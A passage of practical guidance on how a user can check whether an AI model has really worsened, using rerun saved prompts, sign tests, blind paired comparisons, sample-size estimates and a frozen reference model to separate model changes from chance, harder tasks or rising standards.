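When the model starts to seem worse, the user runs the saved prompts again, several times each. More prompts would usually be better than more repeats, but only the saved prompts have old answers to compare with. For tasks with a right answer, the user compares the model's old and new success rates on each prompt. If it does worse on nine prompts, better on three and the same on eight, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.15, so the difference could easily be luck.

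Other answers need a blind test that pairs old answers with new ones and hides the dates. The user chooses the better answer in each pair, without judging whether either is good enough. Rising standards matter much less in this test, because a stricter user is stricter with both answers. On Arena, users' choices between answers stayed steady in 2024, while their verdicts of "both are bad" drifted.

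| What the user finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| New answers are worse in both the assistant and the API | The model changed, or the company runs it differently |
| New answers are worse only in the assistant | The software or system prompt changed |
| The difference disappears when the prompts run again | Chance |
| Old and new answers are equally good, but current work still goes badly | The tasks became harder |
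| Old and new answers are equally good, and both now disappoint | The user's standards rose |

More than one explanation may be true. A small decline may be impossible to detect. If the 3% drop in Anthropic's test meant a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks done correctly, a tester would need nearly 3,000 tasks for each version to detect it reliably. A person who notices a decline within a week has seen either a much larger drop or a chance run of failures.

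A user who rates their assistant's answers every month can use Chen and colleagues' correction by also rating a frozen model, such as an open model run on their own computer with fixed settings. Suppose they were satisfied with 80% of the assistant's answers in January and 65% in June, while their satisfaction with the frozen model's answers fell from 60% to 50% on the same kinds of task. Harder tasks or higher standards probably explain ten points of the assistant's 15-point drop, and the other five might come from a change in the assistant.

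Someone who didn't save old prompts and answers may still find them in their chat history, which many assistants keep. They should pick prompts at random rather than search for conversations they remember fondly. One old answer per prompt is much weaker evidence than several, but it is better than memory alone.
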